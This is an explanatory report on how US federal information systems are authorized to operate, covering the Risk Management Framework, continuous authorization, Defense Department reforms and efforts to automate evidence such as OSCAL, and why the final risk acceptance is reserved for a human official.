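# Automated recommendations for the continuous authorization of US government information systems, with officials making the final decision

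## What is an authorization decision, and who must make it?

Before a US federal agency may run an information system, a senior official must sign a decision called an authorization to operate (ATO). The signature means that the official has examined the security and privacy risk of running the system, accepts that risk on the agency's behalf and will answer for it. The work before the signature follows the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a process that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies.

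Federal policy used to require agencies to repeat this work for each system every three years. Software and threats change faster than that, and since 2013 the policy has pushed agencies toward continuous authorization, in which the official keeps the decision current by reviewing monitoring data at short intervals. Software already collects much of that data and can turn it into a risk score, and an AI model can draft an assessment. An obvious next step is a tool that recommends to the official whether a system should keep running. How far an agency could rely on such a tool depends in part on what the official decides and why the rules give that decision to a person.

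### A benefits website goes through the seven steps

Suppose an agency has built a website where people apply for a benefit, upload proof of income and check when a payment will arrive. The current edition of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) has seven steps.

Most of the *prepare* step is agency-wide. The agency assigns people to roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies safeguards that many of its systems can share. It also draws the website's authorization boundary, which defines the servers, databases and programs that the authorization will cover.

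Staff then *categorize* the system as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm would follow if its information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. If parts of the system have different levels, the whole system takes the highest one. Leaked income records would do real harm to applicants, so suppose this site is rated moderate.

In the *select* step, the agency uses the impact level to choose the system's controls. A control is a security or privacy safeguard that a system must have, such as disabling unused accounts. NIST keeps a catalog of controls, SP 800-53, with a baseline set for each impact level. The agency starts from the moderate baseline and adjusts it to the website's circumstances. If the agency's data center already controls who enters the building, and a central office already runs the login service, the website inherits those protections and its team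 does not have to build them. NIST calls these common controls, and calls a control hybrid when the system and a shared provider each supply part of it.

To *implement* the remaining controls, the team puts them in place and describes in a security plan how each one works. A control assessor must then *assess* whether each one is in place correctly, operates as intended and produces the result the agency wanted. The assessor does not reassess inherited controls, because someone else has assessed them and another official has accepted their risk. This avoids much repeated work, but it also means that the official who authorizes the website relies partly on evidence from people outside the project.

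Suppose the assessor finds two problems. Accounts of departed employees stay open for up to a month, and the site converts uploaded files with a software library whose maker no longer fixes flaws. Those findings go to the authorizing official, the senior federal official who decides whether to *authorize* the system. If the official authorizes it, the site goes live and the *monitor* step begins. Staff watch for changes in the system and its surroundings, reassess controls, keep the documents current and report to the official until the agency retires the site. Teams don't always follow the steps in order. They may have to return to selecting controls after a large change during monitoring, and a team that releases software in short cycles may repeat several steps many times.

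### The authorization package and the risk that remains

The authorizing official bases the decision on an authorization package, which the system owner (the person responsible for the website) puts together. It contains the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, usually an executive summary, and a plan of action and milestones, which lists the unfixed weaknesses and how and when the team plans to fix them. Revised guidance from June 2026, which NIST announced in *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, covers three connected plans, for security, privacy and supply chain risk. Because the benefits site handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official must also review the package before the authorizing official acts on it.

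For each weakness, the official can require a fix or accept the risk. In the example, the official might require the team to close the old accounts before launch. Replacing the file library could take six months, and the official might accept the risk until then on condition that the site opens every upload in an isolated environment. The findings stay on record either way. When assessors retest a repaired control, they add the new result to the report and, under NIST's rules, leave the original unchanged.

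Whatever the official decides, some risk remains after the controls are in place. By signing the authorization, the official accepts this residual risk. Security staff can estimate its size, for instance by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by the harm it would do. In a set of answers on the Authorize step, NIST (2021) distinguishes the size of a risk from the order in which an agency deals with its risks, which depends on factors such as how critical the system is, what resources the agency has and how much risk it tolerates.

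Before accepting a risk, the official is expected by NIST to weigh security and privacy against the needs of the mission, consider which other systems depend on this one, and consult the senior official responsible for risk across the agency. If the paper process for claiming the benefit ends next month, the agency may have good reason to tolerate a weakness that it would reject in a less urgent system. Two officials could agree on every fact in the package and still decide differently if one runs an office with more to lose from a delay. This helps explain why authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or run the program it serves. A security specialist may understand the file library better, but usually has no authority to decide whether avoiding a delay justifies the risk.

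### Four possible decisions

SP 800-37 gives the official four types of decision. The familiar one is the *authorization to operate* (ATO), which lets the website run under stated terms. The official might limit the number of users at first, restrict the hours of operation or order extra logging. Unless the system is under ongoing authorization, the ATO also has a termination date, which the official can move at any time if worries about the system grow.

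A *common control authorization* covers the shared protections. The official responsible for the agency's login service accepts the risk of offering that service to other systems, and the benefits website can then inherit its protections without assessing them again.

An *authorization to use* applies when an agency wants to use a system or cloud service that another federal body has already authorized. The customer agency reviews the existing package and can ask for more information or more controls. Its own official must then accept the risk of putting the agency's data there. An authorization to use is a shorter document than an ATO, but NIST gives the official who signs it the same level of responsibility.

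The remaining type is a *denial of authorization*, which the official issues when the risk is unacceptable and no immediate step would reduce it enough. A new system then stays offline, and a system already operating halts all activity. The official can also rescind an earlier authorization if the owner breaks its terms or violates policy, and letting the monitoring program lapse may be sufficient grounds.

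Halting a benefits site with thousands of applicants would itself do serious harm. An official reviewing a running system must therefore weigh the clear, immediate harm of stopping it against the merely possible harm of letting it run. Any tool that recommends decisions would have to deal with the same imbalance.

### Where the rule comes from

The legal requirements start with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Its section *Federal agency responsibilities*, in the U.S. Code, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting information in proportion to the risk and potential harm. Agency heads must ensure that senior officials assess those risks and reduce them to an acceptable level at reasonable cost. Agencies must also test their security controls at least once a year, partly with automated tools.

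That section does not mention an authorization to operate. In it, Congress required automated testing but left open how an agency should declare a risk acceptable. The requirement for an official to sign off comes from Circular A-130, the policy on managing federal information that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reissued in 2016. Under its Appendix I, agencies must designate senior federal officials to formally authorize systems. Each system needs an initial authorization before it goes into operation, based on an explicit acceptance of the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. The circular also requires agencies to choose their controls from the baselines in SP 800-53.

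Control CA-6 in that catalog, "Authorization", appears in the low, moderate and high baselines. An agency meets it by assigning a senior official to each system, having that official authorize the system before operations begin, and updating the authorization at a frequency the agency sets. The accompanying guidance, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces, calls authorization a federal responsibility and concludes that "authorizing officials must be federal employees". The control itself requires only a senior official, but the circular already limits the choice to federal officials, and NIST describes the role as an inherent function of the US government that only government personnel may fill.

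The rule excludes both software and contractors, however expert. But because the requirement is in a circular and a standard, OMB and NIST could revise much of it without a new act of Congress, at least as far as this section of FISMA goes. They have shown no sign of loosening the accountability behind it. In January 2026, the director of OMB repeated in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) that each agency head is ultimately responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network.

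### What the official may hand to someone else

Authorizing officials have other jobs, and few of them read every page of an authorization package. The framework allows for this by letting them empower a designated representative to "coordinate and conduct the day-to-day activities associated with managing risk". According to NIST, the official can delegate everything to this representative except "the authorization decision and signing of the associated authorization decision document". NIST equates making that decision and signing the document with accepting the risk.

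The framework divides the Authorize step into five tasks and assigns primary responsibility for each. These assignments show that only a narrow part of the step is reserved for the authorizing official.

| Task | What happens | Who has primary responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| R-1, authorization package | Staff assemble the documents and submit them | System owner or common control provider, with the senior privacy official where personal data is involved |
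| R-2, risk analysis and determination | Someone works out how much risk the system carries | Authorizing official or designated representative |
| R-3, risk response | Someone settles how to respond to each risk | Authorizing official or designated representative |
| R-4, authorization decision | The official decides whether the risk is acceptable | Authorizing official only |
| R-5, reporting | The decision and any serious weaknesses go to other officials | Authorizing official or designated representative |

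Even within R-3, only the authorizing official can accept a risk. The representative can study the file library, estimate how dangerous it is and propose tolerating it for six months, but the official decides whether to do so.

Under NIST's answers on the Authorize step, the system owner cannot also be the authorizing official, because a person who wants the website to launch has a conflict of interest in judging whether it is safe to launch. Acceptance of the risk also belongs to a particular person. When an authorizing official leaves, the successor must review the current decision and the evidence behind it, and signs a new or updated document if the risk looks acceptable. This applies even if the website has not changed, because someone currently in office must have accepted its risk.

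These rules were written for human deputies. They leave open whether an official who sets conditions in advance and lets software apply them has delegated the decision.

### Keeping an authorization current

An ATO with a termination date relies on evidence that becomes outdated. The evidence describes the website around the time of the assessment, and the team may change the site every week after that. Under ongoing authorization, the official drops the termination date and repeatedly reviews fresh evidence instead. In late 2013, OMB told agencies that this would satisfy the old requirement for reauthorization every three years, and directed NIST to explain how to do it. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) provides that explanation, and SP 800-37 Revision 2 keeps most of it.

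A system must meet two conditions to enter continuous authorization. It needs an initial authorization based on a complete review of all its controls, which NIST calls a "zero-based" review because it assumes nothing from earlier assessments. The agency also needs a working continuous monitoring program that covers every implemented control with suitable rigor and at set frequencies. The authorizing official then acknowledges the change and signs a new decision document, so that nobody thinks the old termination date still applies.

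Despite the word "continuous," Dempsey and colleagues ask only that data be collected often enough to support the decisions that officials must make. They point out in a footnote that data collection, however frequent, happens at discrete intervals.

There are two kinds of review. A *time-driven* review happens on a schedule. The 2014 guidance gives the example of an agency that reviews high-impact systems weekly, moderate-impact systems every two weeks and low-impact systems monthly. On that schedule, an official responsible for twenty moderate-impact systems would face about 520 reviews a year, compared with six or seven under the three-year cycle. Agencies may choose longer intervals, but the example shows why an official who has to keep up would be tempted by a summary or a recommendation.

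An *event-driven* review happens as soon as a trigger defined by the agency occurs. For the benefits website, that could be news of a newly discovered flaw in the file library, a decision to start collecting medical records, a rise in the number of failed controls or the arrival of a new authorizing official. Staff or an automated tool can notify the official. NIST's list of triggers also includes crossing thresholds that the agency has set, so a number computed by software can already prompt a review. An upgraded operating system or a move to a new building may also count, but only if the change is likely to affect security or privacy substantively, and each agency writes its own criteria for that. Broader criteria would catch more real changes but also give the official more trivial reviews.

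After each review, the official either acknowledges that the risk remains acceptable or withholds agreement. The agency decides how formal the acknowledgment has to be. SP 800-37 uses the phrase "automated authorization decision", which sounds as if software makes the decision. Dempsey and colleagues explain more clearly that the reporting tool creates the decision *document* and conveys the official's terms to the system owner, while the official remains responsible for understanding and accepting the risk.

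*Reauthorization* is a separate, single decision made at one point in time. It follows a review much like the initial one, although the official may limit it to the part of the system that an event has affected. Under ongoing authorization, agencies mostly use reauthorization when an event pushes the risk above what they tolerate, such as a serious breach or the failure of the monitoring program itself. An event-driven review applies while the remaining risk is still within tolerance. When someone first reports a flaw in the file library, nobody may yet know whether the website's risk is still within tolerance, and the official will often find out through the immediate review.

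NIST considers the move to ongoing authorization impractical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring. It also warns that tools may not produce evidence for every control, or for every part of one, and that people must fill the gaps by hand. Agencies may want to start with low-impact systems, where they can tolerate more risk, and apply what they learn to the rest.

Moderate- and high-impact systems also require an entity independent enough to meet the agency's standard to produce and analyze the evidence, whether that evidence comes from a person or a program. The website's developers could not satisfy this requirement by running their own scanner and forwarding its results.

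### The Defense Department's version

The Defense Department calls its form of ongoing authorization continuous ATO, or cATO. NIST's version concentrates on the system and its controls. Under cATO, the official also approves the team that writes the software, the platform it runs on, and the pipeline, which is the set of automated steps that build, test and release each new version. If the benefits website belonged to a military service and changed several times a day, the official could approve that way of working, and releases that passed the pipeline's tests could go live without a new authorization. The official therefore relies more on the tests. The department announced a new construct in 2025 to replace its RMF process, but cATO remains the usual name for the approach.

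The two terms are easy to confuse because both describe authorization without a fixed expiry date. A civilian agency can have ongoing authorization without approving any pipeline, and a fast pipeline is not enough for authorization.

### What a tool could do, and what is left for the official

A tool could take part in this process in three ways, and the existing rules treat them differently.

It could *gather evidence*, for example by checking every night whether the website has disabled the accounts of people who left. FISMA already requires automated testing, and NIST says it aims to automate every component of the authorization package, which is easier when the package is machine-readable. This role causes little controversy in principle.

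The tool could *estimate risk* by combining the state of the accounts, the flaw in the file library and the sensitivity of the records into a score or a written assessment. NIST encourages agencies to use tools that quantify and display a system's security posture. But the official or the representative must still determine the risk in task R-2, and may have information that the tool lacks, such as the fact that the paper process ends next month.

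It could also *recommend a decision* to keep the site running, keep it running under tighter conditions, or stop it. The framework already comes close to this, since control assessors may recommend fixes if the official asks for them, and SP 800-37 says that an automated reporting tool may recommend fixes too. Advice to replace the file library is about the website, but a recommendation to let the site run for another six months with the old library is about how much risk the agency should accept, which the rules reserve for the official to decide.

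*Accepting the risk* differs from all three because it changes who is responsible. Suppose a tool reports that the library's flaw is now more dangerous, estimates the added risk and recommends thirty more days of operation with uploads switched off. Even if all of that is correct, the authorization terms the official last signed for the website still apply until the official changes them.

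## What has continuous authorization achieved, and where is time still lost?

Military software teams that hold a continuous authorization can now release new versions in days instead of weeks, if their leaders' figures are right. Teams seeking a first authorization can still wait a year or more, and much of that time passes before any official has a package to decide on.

### From a monitoring policy to an authorized pipeline

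When OMB pushed agencies toward continuous monitoring in 2013, the main complaint about authorizations was that they didn't make systems secure enough. The complaint that the process was too slow came later, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Agencies have had a formal duty to monitor continuously since 2014, but Carroll considers it one of the least consistently executed parts of the RMF. Monitoring needs automation that many programs never built and staff who are already busy with new authorizations. Military officials therefore tend to grant authorizations of one to three years and review systems again when the term ends.

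On April 18, 2018, Air Force authorizing official Lauren Knausenberger signed a memorandum approving ongoing authorization for software from Kessel Run, the service's in-house software unit. Bryon Kroger, who led the team, coined the term "continuous authority to operate" for the arrangement. According to Rise8's *History*, the first two applications ran on a classified network, and the team could produce a complete, current authorization package for every release in real time. Kessel Run borrowed some of its methods from two civilian and intelligence projects that had already cut authorization times on shared cloud platforms.

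Kroger went on to found Rise8, which sells this kind of work and so has a commercial interest in the history it tells. Its account of what followed is unexpectedly harsh. Rise8 says that senior leaders began to talk of certifying the people and the process instead of the systems, and that many organizations gained the right to deploy continuously without doing the underlying security work. It calls this "Shadow ATO".

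The complaint matters because it affects what evidence a recommending tool would have. If a team regenerates its whole package at each release, the tool has fresh evidence about the software that is about to run. If officials have approved only the team and its methods, the tool must infer the software's state from how the team made it.

### What the 2024 criteria require

In May 2024 the Department of Defense set common terms for these approvals in its *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*. DevSecOps runs development, security and operations as one continuous workflow. The criteria apply to software factories, meaning the people, tools and automated processes that produce software for a group of users. A factory may deploy its software inside its own authorization boundary or deliver it to another system with a separate ATO, such as a Navy ship.

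An applicant must hold a current ATO with no findings rated High or Very High. The factory must then show competence in three areas.

*Continuous monitoring* covers the system and the pipeline that builds it. The team has to define how much risk is tolerable, decide how often to check each control, and show the results on a dashboard as close to real time as it can. Some automated checks may run every minute, while a manual check may happen once a year. The authorizing official must be able to see test and scan results as they arrive.

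*Active cyber defense* means looking for attackers and responding to them. A certified cybersecurity service provider must support the system. A qualified outside party must try to break into it (a penetration test) within 90 days and every year after that. The team must also keep testing its defenses against techniques that real attackers have used.

The third area is a *secure software supply chain*. The factory must produce a software bill of materials, a list of software components, for its platform and for each product that passes through the factory. It must also explain how it checks those lists when someone publishes a new vulnerability. If the benefits website belonged to such a factory, the unsupported file library would be on its list, and staff should be able to trace a newly published flaw in the library to the site quickly.

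Assessors examine the platform, the processes and the team against all three. Control gates, the automated checkpoints that stop a release when it fails a test, are an important part of the assessment. The team must document what makes each gate open and close, and either demonstrate the gate or supply screenshots of its output.

The department's procedure already includes a scored recommendation followed by a human decision. Assessors score the evidence, combine the scores, identify constraints and draft a recommended decision, which they review with the authorizing official and the department's chief information security officer. The security officer then decides. People do the scoring, once for a whole factory instead of once for each release.

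The security officer can also revoke a cATO after an alert leads to a review. The system may then revert to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official approves. This lets the team keep its software running, though it can no longer change it quickly, and gives officials an option between tolerating a risk and shutting a service down.

### What the teams report

The Marine Corps' authorizing official approves an ATO package within 24 hours, Dave Raley told a cybersecurity conference. Raley leads Operation StormBreaker, a software effort at Marine Corps Community Services, which runs shops and family programs for Marines. ExecutiveGov's *Government Leaders Discuss Using AI to Streamline ATO Review* cites another outlet's reporting for his statement.

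That figure covers only the final step. Raley didn't say how long packages took to prepare, how many there were or what share were rejected. The figure alone doesn't show whether a 24-hour approval reflects evidence so clear that the official needs little time with it, or a cursory look.

Leo Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, gave more detailed numbers for his service in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). The Army had four approved cATO platforms at the time, one at a command and three in program offices. One pipeline, which includes hardware, went from two simultaneous development efforts to 23. Its latest delivery took about a week, compared with 30 to 45 days the traditional way. He said a second platform was delivering code for defensive cyber operations every day with little human review.

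If the comparison is fair, the delivery was four to six times as fast. But Garciga picked this pipeline as probably the Army's most successful, the shorter time comes from one delivery, and the longer time is an estimate of how long the work would normally have taken. The authorization also came with an automated pipeline, so it's unclear from the interview how much of the gain came from each. Garciga gave no figures on security incidents or on how often a pipeline passed a release it should have stopped.

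The usual estimates of the old process have similar weaknesses. According to a playbook from the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center, quoted in FedTech (2025), a first ATO takes six months to three years, and the delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million per system to operating costs. Raley, a leading advocate of cATO, belongs to the working group that produced the playbook and so contributed to both the "before" and "after" figures. The two figures also measure different things, since the first covers an entire authorization and the second covers the official's approval of a finished package.

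I expect the direction of these results to hold up, because a team that no longer waits for a signature on each update should deliver updates faster. The size of the gain is uncertain, and the effect on security is unreported.

### No common clock

Carroll searched public sources and internal government repositories but found no baseline for how long authorizations take, either overall or at any stage. Carroll therefore relied on official documents, congressional testimony, academic papers, news reports and the experience of officials, program managers and contractors, and combined these in a hypothetical case about a program manager trying to field a commercial swarm of AI-controlled drones with three military services.

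This method can show where and why people meet obstacles but not how often, and Carroll calls the resulting timeline illustrative. Some of the people Carroll consulted are advocates of continuous authorization, including Kroger and Raley, whom Carroll thanks for sharing their experience.

Reports of how long authorization takes differ partly because each party starts counting at a different point. A program manager counts from the contract award, a contractor from the day the security requirements become clear, and an authorizing official from the arrival of a complete package. For the same system, the program manager might accurately report eighteen months and the official six weeks.

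Carroll's report comes closest to a sample with a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 federal projects it had worked on. Timelines ran as long as 36 months. In more than half of the projects, people lost time waiting for credentials or access to an online portal. For projects that took over a year, respondents cited unclear or inaccessible expectations as one cause. Twenty projects from one firm are too few to represent the government, but they show a kind of delay, waiting for access, that risk analysis would not shorten.

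### Before the first step

A newcomer must first find an official with the legal authority to approve the system, and Carroll found no consolidated, accessible directory of these officials. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, divided by subjects such as aircraft, finance and civil engineering, and a system for monitoring buildings on a base could fall under more than one official. The right official may also be unavailable. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year.

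Applicants ask around for any official with the authority and time to take them on, a practice insiders call "authorizing official shopping". They have a reason to prefer one who reportedly wants less paperwork or applies a looser standard. The search takes months and may also weaken security, because the official who accepts a system's risk is then the one most willing to do so.

After finding an official, the applicant must work out what that person wants. Officials use different templates, favor different assessment methods and care most about different controls, and they often leave those preferences unwritten or keep them on portals that outsiders can't open. Expectations can be missing from contracts too. In a 2021 review that Carroll cites, the Government Accountability Office found that three of five weapon programs had signed contracts without cybersecurity requirements. The contractors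 learned what the official expected only after the price and schedule had been set on other assumptions.

The package then waits for review. A senior official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. For 200 moderate-impact systems, NIST's example schedule would require about twenty reviews every working day. Carroll reports that officials often lack deep technical knowledge of everything they authorize, so a package that "looks right" gets through more easily, whatever the state of the system.

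Authorizing officials also have an incentive to wait. An official may take the blame for a breach but faces no penalty for a late system, so asking for another document is always the safer choice. Program managers have the opposite incentive, because their superiors judge them on delivering a working product on time and good security is mostly invisible. Carroll concludes that most reforms have tried to speed up the existing process without changing these incentives.

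### Who gains from a faster recommendation

Suppose a new vendor built the benefits website and needed twelve months to get it authorized. The vendor spent five months finding an official and learning the requirements, four months implementing controls and collecting evidence, one month in assessment, and two months in the official's queue. A tool that gave the official a sound recommendation overnight might remove nearly all of the two-month wait, but the whole process would still take about ten months.

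Now suppose the site is already authorized and its team wants to release an update. The team builds and tests the update in five days, then waits thirty days for someone to review it. The same tool could cut the total from thirty-five days to six. I invented all of these numbers, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Speeding up a stage can save no more time than the stage took, and review can take most of the total time for a system already in operation.

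The two cases also differ in the evidence available. For a running site, a tool can compare the change with months of scan results, past decisions and known weaknesses. A first-time applicant has little history and needs an initial review of every control. Until the vendor finds an official, there is nobody to receive a tool's recommendation.

Carroll also concludes that nearly every claim of an "ATO in a day" or a similarly fast approval concerns a program that had already built its pipeline and established a relationship with an official. StormBreaker is one of Carroll's examples. The 2024 criteria fit this pattern, since an applicant needs an ATO before applying for a cATO.

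However, a newcomer that builds its application for an approved platform can in some cases inherit more than 80 percent of the required controls, according to Carroll, and so starts much closer to an established program. Faster reviews of existing systems could also give officials time for new ones, if they use it that way. A tool that told vendors early which evidence an official would require could help them before they join the queue.

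An Air Force official's approval of software does not automatically cover Army units that want to use it. Reciprocity, the practice of accepting another organization's assessment, is supposed to spare the second official most of the work. But Carroll found that the second official may want different controls, may be unable to find or open the first package, and gains little from relying on a colleague's judgment. Many program offices give up on reciprocity and start the authorization again. A recommendation written around one official's preferences would be similarly hard to reuse at the next office.

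### The 2025 construct

The department's largest attempt to fix the problem is the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it released in September 2025. Katie Arrington, then its acting chief information officer, had said earlier that year that she was "blowing up the RMF". But according to ExecutiveGov, Dave McKeown, the chief information security officer, said the department would keep the framework and shift its emphasis from checklists toward automation and the ability to survive attacks.

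The published diagram fits McKeown's description better. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* groups the work into five phases and matches each to steps of the NIST framework.

| Phase | RMF steps | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | A team forms and selects the security and survivability requirements |
| Build | Implement | Developers put the requirements in place |
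| Test | Assess | Staff review automated test reports and fix weaknesses, and testers try to break into high-risk systems |
| Onboard | Authorize | A cybersecurity service provider reviews the risk, validates critical controls and connects the system fully, or partly with isolation |
| Operations | Monitor | Staff follow dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer can disconnect a system |

All seven RMF steps remain, and the main changes are in when the work happens and who does it. Automated monitoring begins during development instead of after authorization, and the cybersecurity service provider, which defends the network day to day, joins the team at the design stage.

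In the diagram, the provider's watch officer decides whether to disconnect a high-risk system, and the authorizing official doesn't appear. Someone on shift can act within minutes, which a senior official with hundreds of systems usually can't. Disconnection may also be easier to delegate because it doesn't require anyone to accept further security risk, though it can do a lot of harm if people depend on the service.

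Ten principles accompany the phases, and the Department of Defense's *Strategic Tenets* describes each in one sentence. Automation, continuous monitoring and DevSecOps carry over from the 2024 criteria. The principles on inheriting shared controls and on reciprocity are meant to spare teams repeated work. Two more cover surviving attacks and responding to them, and another two call for role-based training and for assessments that take account of threats. The remaining principle, "critical controls", could matter most to applicants, because it implies that some safeguards count for more than others and that officials could agree on which. But its one-sentence description does not list those safeguards or give the threshold at which a system would pass.

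In August 2026, almost a year after the release, Carroll judged that it was too early to assess the construct's effect. The construct covers more of the known obstacles than any earlier reform, and Carroll acknowledges that the department may have unpublished implementation plans. The construct seems best suited to cloud software that fits an approved platform. Carroll doubts that it will do much for commercial products designed without government rules in mind, or for field equipment such as the drones.

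### A deadline from Congress

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 addresses the incentives directly. According to Carroll, section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for authorizations across the department, creates an expedited route for review and appeal when one runs late, and requires stalled cases to be escalated. It also requires a written justification for delays and biannual reports to Congress on the department's ATO decisions and denials, the qualifications of its workforce and possible improvements to the RMF.

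An official who could once defer a decision without consequence must now explain the delay. Carroll considers this the only reform to change the accountability structure, but leaves open whether the department will apply the deadlines firmly enough to change behavior. The law does not cover officials in the intelligence agencies, so a military system that handles certain intelligence data may still need a second authorization from an official who is not bound by the deadlines.

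The reports to Congress could eventually supply part of the missing baseline if the department defines when timing starts. If it starts only once the package is complete, the reports will not count the months spent searching for an official. Deadlines also make a tool that prepares decisions quickly more useful, but they increase the temptation to sign whatever it recommends when time is short.

### What the September 2026 instruction changes

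The latest addition is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a general software instruction from the Department of War, the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department. It took effect on September 8, 2026. Press coverage concentrated on its rules for code written with AI. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain accountable for such code and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety.

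Its provisions on authorization received less attention. All software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how it was built and how secure it is. The department's components must use continuous authorization strategies and must authorize and protect their pipelines as critical infrastructure. Evidence of compliance with the security rules becomes a required input to risk management.

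The strongest provision concerns reciprocity. Software platforms and factories are to share standard evidence, including the weaknesses that remain, and authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". Under earlier guidance, officials were encouraged to reuse each other's assessments but were still expected to consider each case carefully. If officials comply, a system authorized by one service should reach the others with much less repeated work. Under the instruction, the chief information officer is to define the evidence formats, and much will depend on them.

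The Department of War requires more than automated evidence. Software teams must still plan periodic, independent government tests to check the automated findings and explore paths an attacker might take. For cloud software that the department rents, authorizing officials must continue to issue and maintain an ATO. The department's instruction also calls for delegating decisions to the lowest practical level, but it has no provision allowing software to accept a risk.

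It is unclear how all this relates to the 2025 construct. The instruction refers to "risk management processes" in general and lists neither the construct nor the department's own RMF instruction among its references. It also sets no deadline for an authorization decision and doesn't help a newcomer find the right official.

The Army has a project aimed more directly at newcomers. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Army planned to use AI to examine vendors' code in an isolated environment, so that their software could join its network sooner. That might shorten the technical review of a product the Army has never run, but the vendor would still need an authorizing official with the time and willingness to accept the product's risk.

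## How is evidence about a system put into a form that a machine can test?

The Department of War now requires machine-readable evidence for the software on its networks, but its chief information officer still has to define the formats. Civilian agencies have made more progress. NIST has spent years breaking controls into testable statements, and since 2025 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses commercial cloud services for government use, has approved some products largely on automated results. Much of the difficulty is in turning a sentence written for people into a yes-or-no question, which someone has to do before any software runs.

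### One rule about unused accounts

The assessor of the benefits website found that accounts of departed employees stayed open for up to a month. The relevant requirement in SP 800-53 is AC-2(3), which adds to the account management control for moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency must disable an account within a set time once the account has expired, no longer belongs to anyone, violates the agency's policy or has been unused for a set period. NIST lets the agency set both times. Suppose the agency sets a limit of 45 days without use and allows one day after that to disable the account.

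SP 800-53A, the companion volume for assessors, splits the requirement into determination statements, one for each of the four conditions and others for whether the agency has chosen its time limits. The assessor can examine records, interview staff or test the mechanism itself to decide whether each statement is satisfied or "other than satisfied".

A program could test the statement on unused accounts by fetching the website's list of staff accounts every night and flagging any that is still enabled more than 46 days after its last use. Suppose the list has 400 accounts and three are problems. A contractor last logged in to one of them 60 days ago, so it fails the test. Nobody has ever used the second, so it has no last-login date, and a carelessly written comparison will skip it. The third belongs to a program that produces tax statements every January. The account looks abandoned for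 most of the year, but disabling it would break the service. The agency has to decide in advance how the test treats the last two cases, and a person has to approve any exception.

The other three conditions need different data. Expiry is easy to test if each account has an end date. To find accounts that no longer belong to anyone, the program must compare the list with personnel records, so the result is only as current as the personnel office's last update. No single query can find every account that violates policy, because someone must first use judgment to work out what the policy forbids.

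A useful record of the night's run includes the time, the version of the test, the source of the account list, how many accounts the program examined and which ones failed. In the authorization package, the failure goes into the assessment results under the statement it concerns. If the team can't fix it at once, it also goes into the plan of action and milestones, with a date for the fix.

### Comparing the desired state with the actual one

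NIST set out a general version of this method in Interagency Report 8011 (IR 8011), a series on automating control assessments that began in 2017. Its basic unit is the *defect check*. Someone writes down the desired state of the system as data, a tool collects the actual state, and any difference between them is a defect. An analyst splits a control into its determination statements and writes a defect check for each one that a test can settle, leaving the rest to human assessors.

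IR 8011 also groups controls by *security capability*, a purpose that several controls share, such as knowing which devices are on the network. If a former employee's account is still open, both the account control and a separate control on employee departures have failed. When the two are grouped, one check can supply evidence for both, and staff are more likely to look for a common cause, such as a personnel office that reports departures once a month.

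The specification of the desired state needs as much scrutiny as the test. If someone typed a limit of 450 days instead of 45, nearly every account would pass. A team under pressure could also make a failed test pass by loosening the specification, so the agency needs to know who changed it and when.

In 2025 NIST released a draft revision of the first volume under a new title that begins "Testable Controls". *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a report on automating cloud assessments, recommends the draft for its treatment of automated testing. The report also draws on the draft to explain that the purpose of continuous monitoring is to have people respond to risks, and that displaying results is not enough.

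### OSCAL, from catalog to results

Another agency's tools can do little with a result that sits in one vendor's dashboard. NIST addresses this with the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of standard file structures for security documents. In *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, Iorga and Nguyen (2025) compare it to the shipping container, which let ports handle any cargo with the same cranes. OSCAL has three layers and seven published models, and the rule on unused accounts would appear in each of them.

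| Layer | Model | What it could hold for the unused accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalog | The text of AC-2(3), with its two blanks |
| Control | Profile | The choice of this control for a moderate system, with the blanks filled in |
| Implementation | Component definition | The maker's description of how its login software can disable accounts |
| Implementation | System security plan | How the benefits website uses that feature |
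| Assessment | Assessment plan | Which test to run and on which accounts |
| Assessment | Assessment results | What the test observed, when, and whether the statement is satisfied |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | The accounts still open, with dates for closing them |

Identifiers connect OSCAL files, so a program can trace a failed test to the sentence in SP 800-53 it is based on, or find every security plan that refers to a revised control. Software can convert the files between three common data formats without loss. NIST publishes both SP 800-53 and SP 800-53A in OSCAL, so agencies don't have to retype them.

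OSCAL standardizes where a statement goes in a file, but doesn't establish whether it is true. A security plan can contain the sentence "the system disables unused accounts automatically" in a valid file even if no test supports it. Software can usefully check that the file has no missing parts and that its references lead somewhere, but an official who hears that a package is "fully machine-readable" doesn't yet know how much of it anyone has tested.

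### What happened to the 2024 requirement

In a July 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, OMB required agencies to make sure by July 25, 2026 that their compliance and inventory tools could take in and produce authorization and monitoring records in OSCAL, "or any succeeding protocol as identified by FedRAMP" (FedRAMP, *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, had until January 2026 to start receiving these records by automated means as far as possible.

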